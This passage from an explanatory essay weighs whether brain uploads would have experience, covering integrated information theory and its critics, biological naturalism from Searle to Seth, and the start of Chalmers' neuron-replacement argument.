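Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, did this for a larger case. Their target system had four units, P, Q, R and S, connected in loops and following fixed rules. The computer simulating it had 117 units, including data registers, program registers that held the target's rules, a multiplexer to select the right instruction, a clock, and frequency dividers that slowed the clock's signal. The computer took eight updates to compute each step of the target, and it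 reproduced the target's sequence of states indefinitely.

| | Target system | Computer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Complexes | 1, made up of all four units | 24, all small |
| φs of the whole | above zero | 0 |
| Φ | 391.25 ibits | no complex above about 6 ibits |

According to IIT, each of the 24 complexes would be a separate subject, so their values don't add up to a richer experience. The result held across the computer's states, so its score didn't depend on the moment chosen.

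The researchers then had the computer simulate a different system, four units following Rule 110, a simple rule whose patterns can in principle carry out any computation. The new system's cause-effect structure differed greatly from that of P, Q, R and S, but the computer's hardly changed. Loading a program changes the states of some registers but not the wiring, which is what breaks the computer into fragments. Marshall and colleagues add that the same design could be enlarged to simulate any system to any precision, and that its structure would stay just as simple.

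A defender of uploads could object that the computer should be described at a coarser level than its individual logic gates. If eight updates count as one step and each data register as a single unit, the computer might look just like P, Q, R and S. IIT allows larger units and longer time steps, but only if each larger unit also meets the postulates, however convenient the grouping is for an engineer. Much of the verdict on uploads depends on this rule. Marshall and colleagues report that the computer still fails at these coarser levels, because the units that meet the postulates don't line up with the simulated ones, and because signals pass through bottlenecks that separate one part of the machine from another.

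Three features of the result limit what it shows about emulated brains. Chandaria and colleagues point out that the computer matched the target's inputs and outputs but not its algorithm, so it was a weaker imitation than a neuron-by-neuron emulation would be. A functionalist who thinks experience depends on the algorithm could agree that this computer lacks whatever experience the target has. Findlay and colleagues extend the conclusion to the simulation of neurons, but in their abstract they say only that a computer could "possibly" simulate them without replicating experience. The 117-unit calculation was feasible only because the computer's bottlenecks allowed shortcuts, and nobody has done a similar calculation for a real processor.

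The third limit comes from a change in the theory. Marshall and colleagues now hold that a system needs some randomness in its behavior, because otherwise it does not give itself a range of alternative states. The four-unit target was fully deterministic, like the pair of copying units above, so they propose repeating the comparison with randomness built into both systems. The answer may well be the same, since noise does not remove a bottleneck, but the published figure of 391.25 ibits was calculated under rules that the theory's proponents are revising.

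### Simulated stars and silicon brains

In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argued that a computer simulating every neuron and synapse of a human brain would not be conscious. They compared it with a computer simulating a giant star. The computer does not bend space-time as a real star would, because the simulation changes its calculations but not its mass. Similarly, according to integrated information theory, experience depends on the causal power of the computer's physical parts, which simulating a brain does not change.

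The star analogy explains the theory but gives no independent reason to believe it. Some things survive simulation, since a simulated calculator really adds and a simulated chess player really wins games. Functionalists and IIT's proponents disagree about whether experience is more like gravity or more like arithmetic. The analogy appeals to people who already think experience is a physical property of the thing that has it.

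Tononi and Koch allowed that the computer might have some experience, since it is as real as a brain and its parts do have causal power. They suspected that it would break down into many "mini-complexes", because each element in a digital circuit connects to only a few others, and that these would exist on the very short time scale of the computer's clock. They wrote in their abstract that computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing". Any experience would belong to bits of circuitry and have nothing to do with the person being emulated. The chip would have roughly the same flickers of experience whether it was simulating a grieving person or calculating a spreadsheet.

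Other work in the IIT tradition reaches the same conclusion about artificial intelligence. According to *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024), computers may soon navigate, answer questions and appear to pursue goals just as people do, without experiencing anything. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a critical essay by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, explains that under IIT the program makes no difference to whether a computer is conscious, even if it flawlessly simulates a human brain. Shanahan's criticism of IIT relies partly on the case of gradual replacement.

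IIT does not require living cells. In *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), Albantakis and Tononi write that an artificial silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense that people are if it met all the postulates and had a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Campero, Shiller and colleagues separate the question of whether computation is enough for experience from whether digital machines can have it. Someone can answer no to the first and still allow that suitably built digital hardware would be conscious. Nobody has yet calculated whether any existing neuromorphic machine would qualify as conscious under IIT.

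Under IIT, whether an uploaded population is conscious therefore depends on the physical structure of the machines that run it. Two companies could run copies of the same person, one on ordinary processors and one on a physical network whose elements act on one another as the person's neurons did. Both copies would say the same things, but the theory implies that only the one on the physical network could feel anything.

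### Conscious grids

IIT gives an intelligent computer a low score but gives some unintelligent objects a high one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that the theory would ascribe experience to a simple circuit that decodes Reed-Solomon codes, the error-correcting codes used on compact discs. If the circuit were large enough, IIT would rate it as vastly more conscious than a human being.

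Aaronson's follow-up post, *Giulio Tononi and Me*, includes a 14-page reply by Tononi, "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)". Tononi accepted the conclusion, arguing that a large grid of simple connected elements really would have experience, something like the feeling of extended space that a person has when looking at a blank wall. IIT's proponents have since made this part of the theory, and Albantakis describes how the cause-effect structure of a grid mirrors the way points in visual space include and connect with one another.

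People who find the idea of a conscious error-correcting circuit absurd have a reason to reject IIT, along with its conclusion that uploads have no experience. But our intuitions about what is conscious come from dealing with animals and people, in whom consciousness and intelligence go together, so they are a weak guide to both circuits and uploads. Someone who trusts the intuition that such a circuit feels nothing should also consider how strongly they would be inclined to think that a talking, laughing upload did feel.

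### The unfolding argument

In 2019 the neuroscientist Adrien Doerig, with Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog, published an objection meant to defeat IIT and every other theory that ties consciousness to causal structure. They called it the unfolding argument. The steps are roughly these:

1. Scientists learn when a person is conscious of something from what the person does, such as giving a report or pressing a button.
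2. For any network with loops, there is a network without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment based on inputs and outputs can tell the two networks apart.
4. Measurements inside the networks can't decide which one is conscious, because the link between inner workings and consciousness is what the theory is supposed to establish.
5. IIT assigns a high Φ to the network with loops and zero to the one without. If the loop-free network is in fact conscious, IIT is false. If IIT's proponents insist that it isn't, no evidence could show them wrong, and the theory is outside science.

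The copying pair shows how unfolding works. An engineer builds a new A and B for every moment, with each pair feeding the next. Ten steps take 22 units, counting the starting pair. Each unit acts only once and nothing loops back, so the system can always be cut in a way that makes no difference, and φs is zero. Its outputs still match those of the original pair at every step. A brain would be much harder to unfold. With one copy of its 86 billion neurons for each millisecond, an hour of behaviour would take about 300 quadrillion units.

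The size of an unfolded brain doesn't answer the objection, which requires only that such a brain be possible. Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalised the objection in 2020 as the "substitution argument". Albantakis explains that, in this version, a theory has a problem if someone could, even in principle, replace a conscious system's mechanisms in a way that made it unconscious but left all its responses unchanged. Those mechanisms would then not be needed to explain any of the data.

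IIT's defenders reject the restriction to outward behaviour. Albantakis replies that in healthy adults, a report is not the only evidence of experience, because the people who give the reports have the experience themselves and can vouch for them. In the unfolded system, nobody would be there to do so. On this view, scientists should test a theory on people, whose reports they can trust, and apply the best-supported theory to everything else. They would then use that theory to judge unusual cases such as the unfolded network, rather than treat the network as a counterexample that experiments missed.

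This reply is reasonable for testing IIT in humans, but it gives weaker support to the theory's conclusion about uploads. Suppose a rival theory made the same predictions as IIT about every human brain, awake, asleep or injured, but held that an emulation of a brain shares its experience. No experiment on people could tell the two theories apart. IIT's defenders would have to argue that their theory explains more with fewer assumptions. That is a respectable way to choose between theories, but it leaves far more room for doubt than a failed prediction would. Albantakis accepts something close to this when she says that the dispute with functionalism will depend on how well each side explains human consciousness, and that more sophisticated machines won't settle it.

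The unfolding argument also applies to other theories. Recurrent processing theory, which ties experience to feedback loops in the brain, faces the same difficulty if the loops must be physical. Someone who accepts the argument in full can keep only theories on which consciousness depends solely on behaviour or the abstract pattern behind it. Those theories favour the view that uploads are conscious, but the argument would support them more because of a rule about what counts as evidence than because of anything discovered about consciousness.

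### What experiments have tested

IIT has some successes in explaining the human brain. The cerebellum contains more neurons than the cortex, yet people can lose it without losing consciousness. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to its wiring, which is divided into many separate modules and carries signals mostly one way. During some seizures the cortex is highly active but all its neurons fire together, leaving few distinct states, and the patient loses consciousness. In dreamless sleep, neurons repeatedly fall silent for short periods, which interrupts the chain of cause and effect.

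The theory also led to a useful test, the perturbational complexity index. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure the complexity of the electrical response. A response that spreads widely and varies from place to place scores high. The index distinguishes conscious from unconscious people well, even among brain-injured patients who cannot respond. Marshall and colleagues count this as a prediction that IIT made before anyone had confirmed it. They also admit that proponents of many newer theories now claim to explain the same balance between variety and unity, so the index supports the general idea more than it supports the identity between experience and cause-effect structure.

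The largest direct test came in 2025, when the Cogitate Consortium published *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* in *Nature*. The consortium included proponents of IIT and of its main rival, global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a network involving the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. The two sides agreed on predictions in advance, and laboratories that belonged to neither side collected the data. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while recording their brain activity with functional MRI, magnetic sensors outside the head or electrodes inside it.

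IIT's proponents had predicted that the back of the cortex would carry the content of what people saw for as long as they saw it, and the results largely supported this. They had also predicted that areas there would stay synchronised throughout, as the parts of one integrated whole should, but the researchers found no such sustained synchrony. The rival theory did no better. Its proponents expected a burst of activity in the front of the brain when an image disappeared, but this was mostly missing. The front of the brain also carried information about only some features of the images.

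These results provide little evidence about whether uploads would have experiences. The experiment measured where and when brain activity occurred, and nobody computed Φ. Even if all of IIT's predictions had come true, a functionalist could have agreed that experience depends on the back of the cortex and still held that an emulation of that region would have it too. The failed prediction about synchrony is evidence against IIT's account of the brain, though its defenders can argue that synchrony is only an indirect sign of integration.

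A more central prediction of IIT is that a silent neuron that could have fired contributes to experience, while a disabled one does not. Theories based on neural activity alone predict no difference. In 2025, Albantakis described IIT's prediction as under evaluation. If experiments confirmed it, that would support the view that causal capacities matter as well as activity. But functionalists could also accept that result, because a working emulation contains silent neurons that would have fired given different input.

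### The "pseudoscience" dispute

In September 2023, after the press reported early results of the Cogitate tests, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected that journalists had presented a test of a few secondary predictions as support for the whole theory. They considered its central claims untested and noted that it implies, for example, that inactive grids of logic gates can be conscious. Many other scientists, including some who doubt IIT, thought the label unfair.

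The argument moved to *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. A group that included Michał Klincewicz argued that the core of the theory is unscientific. Tononi and colleagues replied that the dispute was between two approaches to studying consciousness, one that starts from experience and one that starts from the functions a system performs. Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth, the neuroscientist who defends biological naturalism, wrote a third piece urging both sides to drop the accusations.

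Integrated information theory (IIT) is poorly described as "pseudoscience", since its proponents publish exact formulas, agree to hostile tests and see some of their predictions fail. The critics' narrower point about evidence is stronger. Researchers distinguish "weak" IIT, the search for measurable signs of integration in the brain, from "strong" IIT, the claim that every experience is identical to a cause-effect structure, in any kind of system. Nearly all of the evidence concerns weak IIT, but the conclusion that an emulated brain would have no experience depends entirely on strong IIT, the part of the theory with the least support. A person could think that integration is a good clue to consciousness in hospital patients and have no opinion about a computer running a brain.

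### Simulations that share the causal structure

Functionalists can also challenge IIT by accepting that causal structure matters and arguing that some simulations have the right kind. Kanai and Ma make this argument in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (June 2026). They agree with IIT's proponents that behaviour is not enough for consciousness, and that an outside observer's description of a machine cannot make it conscious. They think a conscious system must have the right organisation in its own physical workings, where experimenters could detect it by interfering with the parts. But they describe this organisation as a computation, so the same organisation could exist in a brain, a neuromorphic chip or a simulation.

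Kanai and Ma's test case resembles the copying pair. It has two variables, x and y, and an input. At each step x takes y's last value, and y takes x's last value unless the input is on, in which case it takes the opposite. With the input off, the system is exactly A and B. They then compare several machines that produce the same outputs. In one, two physical registers hold x and y and keep updating each other. Setting the second register to a chosen value changes what follows, just as changing y would in the original. An unfolded version has no such register, because the role of y passes from one component to the next. To imitate a lasting change to y, an experimenter would have to alter a whole series of components. In a table that lists the right output for every history of inputs, nothing responds to interference as y does.

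Their criterion therefore distinguishes a machine with loops from its unfolded double, which no test of inputs and outputs could do. If experience depends on the organisation that the criterion captures, the machine with the two registers shares whatever experience the original has, whether or not we call it a simulation. They present this as a conditional claim, and don't say that every simulation is conscious, that any present computer qualifies, or that theories based on biology are false. Their mathematics covers only deterministic systems that move through a finite number of states in discrete steps, and they acknowledge that realistic systems can't be expected to match exactly.

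Kanai and Ma demand that anyone who denies experience to a simulation name the structure it lacks. IIT's proponents do name one, so the paper does not refute IIT, but it does show where the two sides disagree. For Kanai and Ma, the registers are real parts of the machine because they hold stable values and interfering with them has lawful effects. The clocks and selectors that carry a value from one register to another are only the means by which one register acts on the other, much as one neuron acts on the next through chemistry. On IIT, the clocks and selectors are units in their own right, and the registers count as larger units only if they pass the same tests of integration as a complex.

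An upload on an ordinary computer probably does well by the first standard but badly by the second. Its simulated neurons hold values in memory, and changing one neuron's value would change what the others do next, but the same few processors handle all of these values in turn. IIT's proponents argue that a thing with causal power of its own cannot be built from parts that lack it, so they impose the stricter rule on larger units. Functionalists can answer that the rule would be just as hard to verify as the conclusion it supports, since two machines that differ only in whether they satisfy it would respond identically to every change made to their simulated neurons.

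## Why biological naturalism denies experience to an uploaded mind

Under integrated information theory (IIT), a silicon machine could have experience if its parts acted on one another in the right way, but biological naturalists require more than this. Searle began the modern debate with an argument about programs in general, and Seth and others have since tried to identify what living brains have that programs lack.

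### The Chinese room

Searle published his argument in 1980, in a paper called *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He was attacking claims about software that answered questions on short stories. In one story a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program could correctly answer that he had not eaten it, and some researchers thought this showed that the program understood the story. Searle's reply goes roughly like this:

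1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a stock of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English.
2. People outside pass in a story and some questions, all in Chinese. To him they are meaningless shapes.
3. The rulebook tells him which shapes to send back in response to which shapes. He follows it exactly, as a computer follows a program.
4. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's.
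5. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, although he has done everything that a computer does when it runs the program. So running the program is not enough for understanding.

Searle held that a program handles symbols only by their shape, while a thought is about something, such as a hamburger. He concluded that no amount of symbol manipulation adds up to meaning. His 1980 paper was mostly about understanding, but the argument extends easily to experience. Someone could work by hand through a program that models a toothache, and write "ouch" at the right moments, without feeling pain.

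The best-known answer to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply. Its proponents say the man in the room is only one component, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook, symbols and scratch paper. They point out that nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

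Searle's answer works only if the man would know about any understanding inside him. Critics can say that the man's brain now supports two minds, one that speaks English and one that speaks Chinese, and that the English speaker has no access to the other. Searle objected that the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the answers are correct, which is the kind of evidence he was disputing. That objection is fair, but the man's ignorance of Chinese is no better as evidence that the second mind is absent.

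### An emulation that copies neurons

A rulebook for conversation may contain nothing that corresponds to how a Chinese speaker thinks, so Searle's critics proposed a program that simulates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. This amounts to whole brain emulation. Searle responded with a man who operates a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Following instructions, the man opens and closes valves, and the right answers come out at the far end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. The pipes copy the pattern of the neurons' firing but lack what he called the brain's causal powers, meaning its ability to produce mental states.

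Searle thought that brains produce consciousness through their biochemistry, much as stomachs digest food, and a computer model of a stomach will not digest a pizza. He did not claim that only brains could produce consciousness. He thought that a machine with the same powers as a brain would have a mind, and that scientists would have to find out which materials could provide those powers. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, points out that Searle explicitly limited his doubts to standard twentieth-century computer designs.

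The water pipes are a weaker case than the Chinese room because people have less basis for their intuitions about them. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. If each passed on one signal a second and the man could handle one signal a second, he would need about three million years to work through one second of the speaker's life. Most people feel sure that no mind could arise from this, but nobody has experience of systems on that scale. Searle could answer that more valves and more time can't create what a few valves lack. A functionalist would ask why the same reasoning doesn't apply to neurons, since no single neuron understands anything.

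Chalmers objected in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that Searle confuses a program with a machine running it. A recipe, like a program, is just a set of symbols and can't be crumbly, but a cake made from it can. A running emulation is likewise a physical process, with causes and effects of its own.

The Chinese room therefore shows that producing the right answers, or having the right program written down, does not by definition amount to having a mind. Searle never identified the powers a mind requires, so the argument does not show that a computer running a neuron-by-neuron emulation lacks them. The philosopher Nicholas Agar's argument against uploading, which he calls Searle's wager, rests on the remaining doubt about whether it has them.

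### Why computation may not be enough

Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives a more detailed account of what a computer might lack. He defines biological naturalism as the claim that consciousness is a property of only living systems, but not necessarily all of them. The article is mostly about artificial intelligence, but Seth lists the wish to escape death by moving into a supercomputer among the motives that make conscious machines seem more likely than they are. That wish could also make people too optimistic about uploads, but it isn't evidence about whether uploads would be conscious.

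Seth's objection to computational functionalism begins with the fact that digital computers follow a finite set of rules for changing a finite set of symbols, as Alan Turing described in 1936. Only the order of the steps matters. An em running at a thousandth of human speed goes through the same steps as a fast one, so a computational functionalist has no reason to expect its experience to be different. In a brain, timing matters because neurons affect one another in continuous time through overlapping signals and electric fields. Brains also have random fluctuations and processes in which a tiny difference can grow into a large one. Computers can approximate all of this but generally can't reproduce it exactly.

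An emulation's failure to match a brain exactly is not much of a problem in itself. Neurons are noisy, so even the same brain restarted from the same state would not behave exactly the same way, and an emulator's errors could be kept smaller than that noise. Seth's stronger argument is that the brain may not have a separate program to copy. Engineers design computers so that the same software gives the same result on any suitable machine. This takes extra energy, because circuits must constantly correct errors to keep each 1 a 1 and each 0 a 0. Brains use so little energy that Seth doubts they work this way. He thinks that if they compute at all, they probably do what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, which can't be separated from the hardware that carries it out and ends when that hardware does.

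Some of Seth's examples show how closely a neuron's signals depend on its chemistry. Nitric oxide carries signals between neurons but passes through cell membranes, so it affects cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released it. The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that an artificial neuron would need to detect it in more places than is feasible. In a 2023 study, Chintaluri and Vogels found that some spikes, the electrical pulses neurons use to signal, also help protect the cell from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds.

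Like living tissue, silicon can function in ways that depend on its physical details. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components happened to sit relative to the chip's power supply, and others worked only at a particular room temperature.

Emulators can respond to each example by adding the missing chemistry to the model. To find out how much they would have to add, Seth suggests using existing measures of whether a system's large-scale behaviour can be predicted and controlled without knowing its small-scale details, as a working computer's can. If these measures showed that the pattern of spikes in a brain depended on metabolism moment by moment, an emulation without metabolism would be a poor copy. But adding metabolism might fix the emulation's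 behaviour without giving it experience. Seth compares this to simulating a storm, since "nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer". Some philosophers reply that a simulated person caught in a simulated storm would feel wet. Seth answers that this assumes computation is enough for feeling, which is the question at issue.

### From bodily regulation to experience

Seth also offers an explanation of why life should matter. It starts from predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and uses the errors to correct itself. In Seth's version, what a person consciously sees is the brain's best guess about what causes those signals. He calls this a "controlled hallucination".

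The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, such as those from the heart and gut, mainly to regulate the body. It can predict a healthy blood pressure and then make the prediction come true, for instance by raising the pressure for a moment as someone stands up. Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel different from sights. Visual experience is full of shapes in space because vision tells people what objects are around them, while emotional experience is mostly good or bad because regulation is about whether the body is doing well.

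Seth then follows regulation down to single cells. A neuron keeps itself alive by rebuilding its own parts and maintaining its own boundary, a property known as autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory lacks this property because it doesn't make itself. Seth links cells to perception through the free energy principle, which holds that an organism must stay within the small range of states in which it can survive. It can do this by minimising free energy, a quantity that it can in principle estimate from its senses and that amounts to prediction error under some simplifying assumptions. Free energy also has a meaning in the physics of metabolism, and Seth suggests that the free energy organisms minimise in perception and in metabolism is, in some physical sense, the same thing. If so, there is no dividing line between staying alive and perceiving.

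Programmers could give an upload a virtual heart and a brain model that regulates it well, but the heart would keep nothing alive. If the upload's simulated blood pressure fell to zero, the computer would keep running, and a technician could restore a backup. The computer would need electricity and cooling, but the simulated brain would regulate neither.

Researchers disagree about the larger claims of the free energy principle, and Seth writes that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

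### What the commentators said

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, agrees with Seth that life matters to consciousness but thinks prediction is the wrong foundation for biological naturalism. His counterexample is the male funnel-web spider, which can live for a long time in its den, ambushing passing prey. Staying there minimizes surprise, but the spider must leave to mate. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether the timing was right, so good timing can't make their later sensations more predictable. In *Being You*, Seth had answered a similar objection by saying that living things must let some things change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a way of keeping anything the same.

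Other critics question the second premise of Seth's argument. As the philosopher Leonard Dung reconstructs it, the first premise is that only living systems can have a certain feature, and the second is that consciousness requires that feature. Seth suggests many candidates, including mortal computation, self-production and the electric fields around mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Dung argues that Seth gives no good reason to think consciousness requires any of them, and a review on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, reaches the same conclusion. Matthias Michel objects in his commentary that sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimise free energy, and that people keep breathing under general anaesthesia.

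Michel's examples don't refute Seth, who claims only that life is necessary for consciousness. Fires need oxygen, though oxygen is often present where nothing is burning. But scientists know that fires need oxygen because they have seen fires go out without it. Seth has no comparable test, because nobody can take the life out of a brain and leave everything else about it unchanged. His article also leaves open what distinguishes conscious living things from unconscious ones.

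The premise that only living systems have the feature is also in doubt. According to the same review, Schwitzgebel argues in his commentary that a robot could produce and maintain itself, and that desktop computers arguably do so already. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, notes that engineers are already building predictive processing into AI systems, and that some neuromorphic chips work in continuous time. He concludes that biological naturalists face a dilemma. If they name a specific property, engineers may soon build it into a machine, which the theory would then have to count as alive. If they keep switching to whatever property machines still lack, their theory only reflects the current limits of machines.

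Kleiner proposes defining biological naturalism as the claim that no formal description captures what all conscious organisms have in common. An emulation is built from a formal description, so this definition would rule out experience for uploads at any level of detail. But it does so by denying that any mathematical theory of consciousness could succeed, which makes it very hard to say what a theory of consciousness should look for instead.

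Another problem, according to the review, is that Seth writes in places as though conscious machines were possible only if computational functionalism were true. But a computer has causal properties besides the computations it performs, such as giving off heat. A functionalist could hold that experience depends on some wider kind of causal organisation that silicon can also have. Even if Seth refuted computational functionalism, he would still have to show that experience depends on biology.

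### Block's question about meat machines

In "Can only meat machines be conscious?" (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2025), the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes a role from its realiser. Fragility is a role, because a fragile thing is one that breaks when hit. Its realiser is whatever makes the thing break, such as weak bonds in a sheet of glass. Similarly, a mental process has a computational role and a biological mechanism that carries it out. Computational functionalists assume that only the role matters for experience, and Block thinks they have not justified that assumption.

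He argues that the choice between role and mechanism affects animals as well as machines. A sophisticated AI system is a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal if the role matters most, but a worse one if the mechanism does, because the animal's neurons work much as human ones do. Anyone who wants to treat both as good candidates would need to explain why each test applies in one case and not in the other. The two tests conflict especially clearly for an upload, which has nearly all of the human role and none of the human mechanism.

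Block suggests that the important mechanism might be electrochemical signalling, in which electrical pulses within neurons alternate with chemical messages between them. Christian de Weerd, who reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, calls this kind of proposal very tentative and says it is unclear how one could convincingly explain why such a mechanism matters. Block's argument gives good reason to doubt that functional role is all that matters for experience, but much less reason to believe in any particular mechanism.

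### Whether a finer simulation would help

Biological naturalists disagree about how much of biology experience requires. On a strict view, only living tissue can have experience. On a moderate view, experience depends on some property of brains that other hardware might share, such as continuous electrical fields or signals with precise physical timing. Seth's preferred version is close to the strict view, but he would not rule out an artificial organism, because he says that living things need not be made of carbon.

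On the strict view, an emulation that tracked every molecule would be no closer to having experience than one that tracked only neurons. It would contain a more precise record but still no living cell, just as a finer weather model contains no more water than a crude one. On the moderate view, extra detail in the software would not be enough either. If experience depends on an electric field, for example, the machine must produce the right kind of field, not just calculate one. Neuromorphic hardware could help, because engineers can build such a field or the right timing into the device.

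More detail would help if neuron-level emulations lacked experience only because they left out some of the brain's relevant functions. Godfrey-Smith and Cao have argued that silicon parts would work differently from neurons because their physical make-up is different. De Weerd notes that many biological naturalists are really fine-grained functionalists, who think that function matters but that few materials can perform the right functions. If they are right about the level of detail but wrong about the materials, a sufficiently detailed emulation might still have experience. Whether more detail would help therefore depends on whether the emulation lacks information about the brain or the machine lacks a necessary physical property.

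Mortal computation, which can't be separated from its hardware, raises a puzzle. If experience is a computation, a digital computer should be able to carry it out at least approximately, but if that computation is mortal, the computer shouldn't be able to carry it out at all. Seth mentions two ways to resolve this. The computer may be performing a different computation that only resembles the original, or computational functionalism may be false. In either case, a close match in behaviour would not guarantee that an upload felt anything.

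The strict view awkwardly implies that experience seems to make no difference to any of the abilities people usually associate with it. Schwitzgebel's essay *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* describes two imaginary systems that learn flexibly, use language, cooperate and plan equally well, though only one of them is conscious. A biological naturalist can accept this implication or predict that the unconscious system would eventually perform worse at something. That prediction would make the view testable, but an upload that never performed worse would then count against it.

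### The missing property

The main objection to biological naturalism is that nobody has shown which biological property experience depends on, or why. Reichert, in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, argues that Seth has not made a conclusive case, and that much of Seth's article explains how biology differs from computers rather than why the difference matters to consciousness. Brains differ from computers in many ways, including being wet and weighing about 1.4 kilograms, and most of those differences surely have nothing to do with experience.

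Biological naturalists can reply that functionalists have not explained experience either. Nobody knows why broadcasting information around a brain, or performing any other function, should feel like something. Only about a third of the philosophers in a 2020 survey accepted functionalism, according to the blog review, so it isn't a consensus that others must overturn. Seth also observes that every known conscious system is alive. But every one also has a brain organised in certain ways, so a functionalist can appeal to the same examples. We can't tell from humans and other animals which feature matters, because in them the two always occur together.

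The philosopher Tom McClelland concludes that agnosticism about artificial consciousness is the reasonable position. De Weerd explains McClelland's argument through global neuronal workspace theory. Evidence from people could show that broadcasting information makes it conscious in brains, but not whether the same broadcasting would make it conscious in a computer. Adding that the broadcasting must happen in a system with metabolism only introduces another hypothesis that the same evidence can't test.

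The philosopher Jonathan Birch is more hopeful, arguing that if a biological property is necessary for consciousness, it should occur in every animal that shows independent signs of consciousness, such as the ability to link two events separated by a gap in time. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, for example, has proposed that consciousness requires warm blood. If cold-blooded animals showed all the signs, that would be evidence against his proposal.

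De Weerd finds two limits to Birch's method that matter for uploads. Humphrey thinks warmth is important because it speeds up nerve signals and keeps them steady, which a computer could do in other ways. So even if every conscious animal were warm-blooded, a cool machine might be conscious. The method also needs animals that lack the property being tested, and all animals have a metabolism. It therefore can't test metabolism, the property closest to what Seth means by life.

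Biological naturalists raise a serious possibility, that an uploaded mind would have no experience, but they have little direct evidence for it. Functionalists have done better at finding what separates conscious from unconscious processing within a brain, but all their evidence comes from systems with living cells. Uploads would have none, so that evidence doesn't directly test whether they would be conscious, and neither side can settle the question by pointing to the other's failure to explain experience.

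### Verdicts on four cases

When engineers place silicon parts in a living brain, the rest of the brain stays alive, so even a strict biological naturalist can expect some experience to remain. Nobody has shown how many neurons could be replaced before that experience changed or ended. *Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary on Seth's article, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that anyone can convincingly limit which materials support consciousness.

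Reviving a preserved brain as living tissue would avoid the problem of a changed substrate, because it would be the same organ. Scanning the preserved brain and running the result on a computer would produce a digital emulation like any other. The technology for revival doesn't exist, and chemically fixed brains would be especially hard to revive. Seth also suspects that a brain needs a body and surroundings to have experience, so he might doubt that a revived brain in a tank would have any.

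The verdicts assume that each system behaves just as the original person would.

| Case | Functionalism | IIT | Moderate biological naturalism | Strict biological naturalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation on a conventional digital computer | Yes, if it copies the organisation that matters | Almost none, and nothing like the person's | No, however detailed the simulation | No, however detailed the simulation |
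| Emulation on neuromorphic hardware | Yes, on the same condition | Possibly, if the physical parts affect one another as neurons do | Possibly, if the hardware has the biological property that matters | No, unless the hardware counts as alive |
| Silicon parts in a living brain | Yes, if the parts do what the neurons did | Depends on how the new parts are physically connected to the rest | Yes at first; later it depends on whether the parts share the property | Yes while enough living tissue remains; no one knows how much is enough |
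| Preserved brain revived as living tissue | Yes, if its organisation survives | Yes, if its physical connections and their effects survive | Yes, if the property returns with life | Yes, though it may also need a body |

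## The argument that replacing neurons one by one preserves experience

Hardly anyone would expect a person to stop feeling because one of their neurons was replaced with a chip that did the same job. The best-known argument that uploads have experience extends this intuition to replacing more and more neurons. Several philosophers had described versions of this scenario before Chalmers (1995) used it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* to argue against every theory on which experience depends on what a system is made of.

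Chalmers defends a principle he calls organisational invariance. It holds that if a system has experience, any other system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has exactly the same kind of experience. A description of that organisation lists the system's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. The description leaves out what the parts are made of, but it must be detailed enough to determine everything the system would do or say. Chalmers expects a neuron-by-neuron account of a brain to be enough. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation and are in matching states at the time. He adds the second condition because a sleeping twin may be organised just like one who is awake without sharing her experiences.

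### From one chip to a whole brain

The argument has six steps:

1. Someone replaces a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts, each of which responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did.
2. The person's behaviour therefore never changes, including what they say about their experience.
3. By the end, no neurons remain. Along the way, experience must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or persist.
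4. Sudden loss is very unlikely, because a single neuron would have to make the difference between rich experience and none.
5. Gradual fading is very unlikely, because partway through there would be a clear-headed person who was wrong about nearly everything they felt.
6. So experience probably persists throughout, and the finished upload has it.

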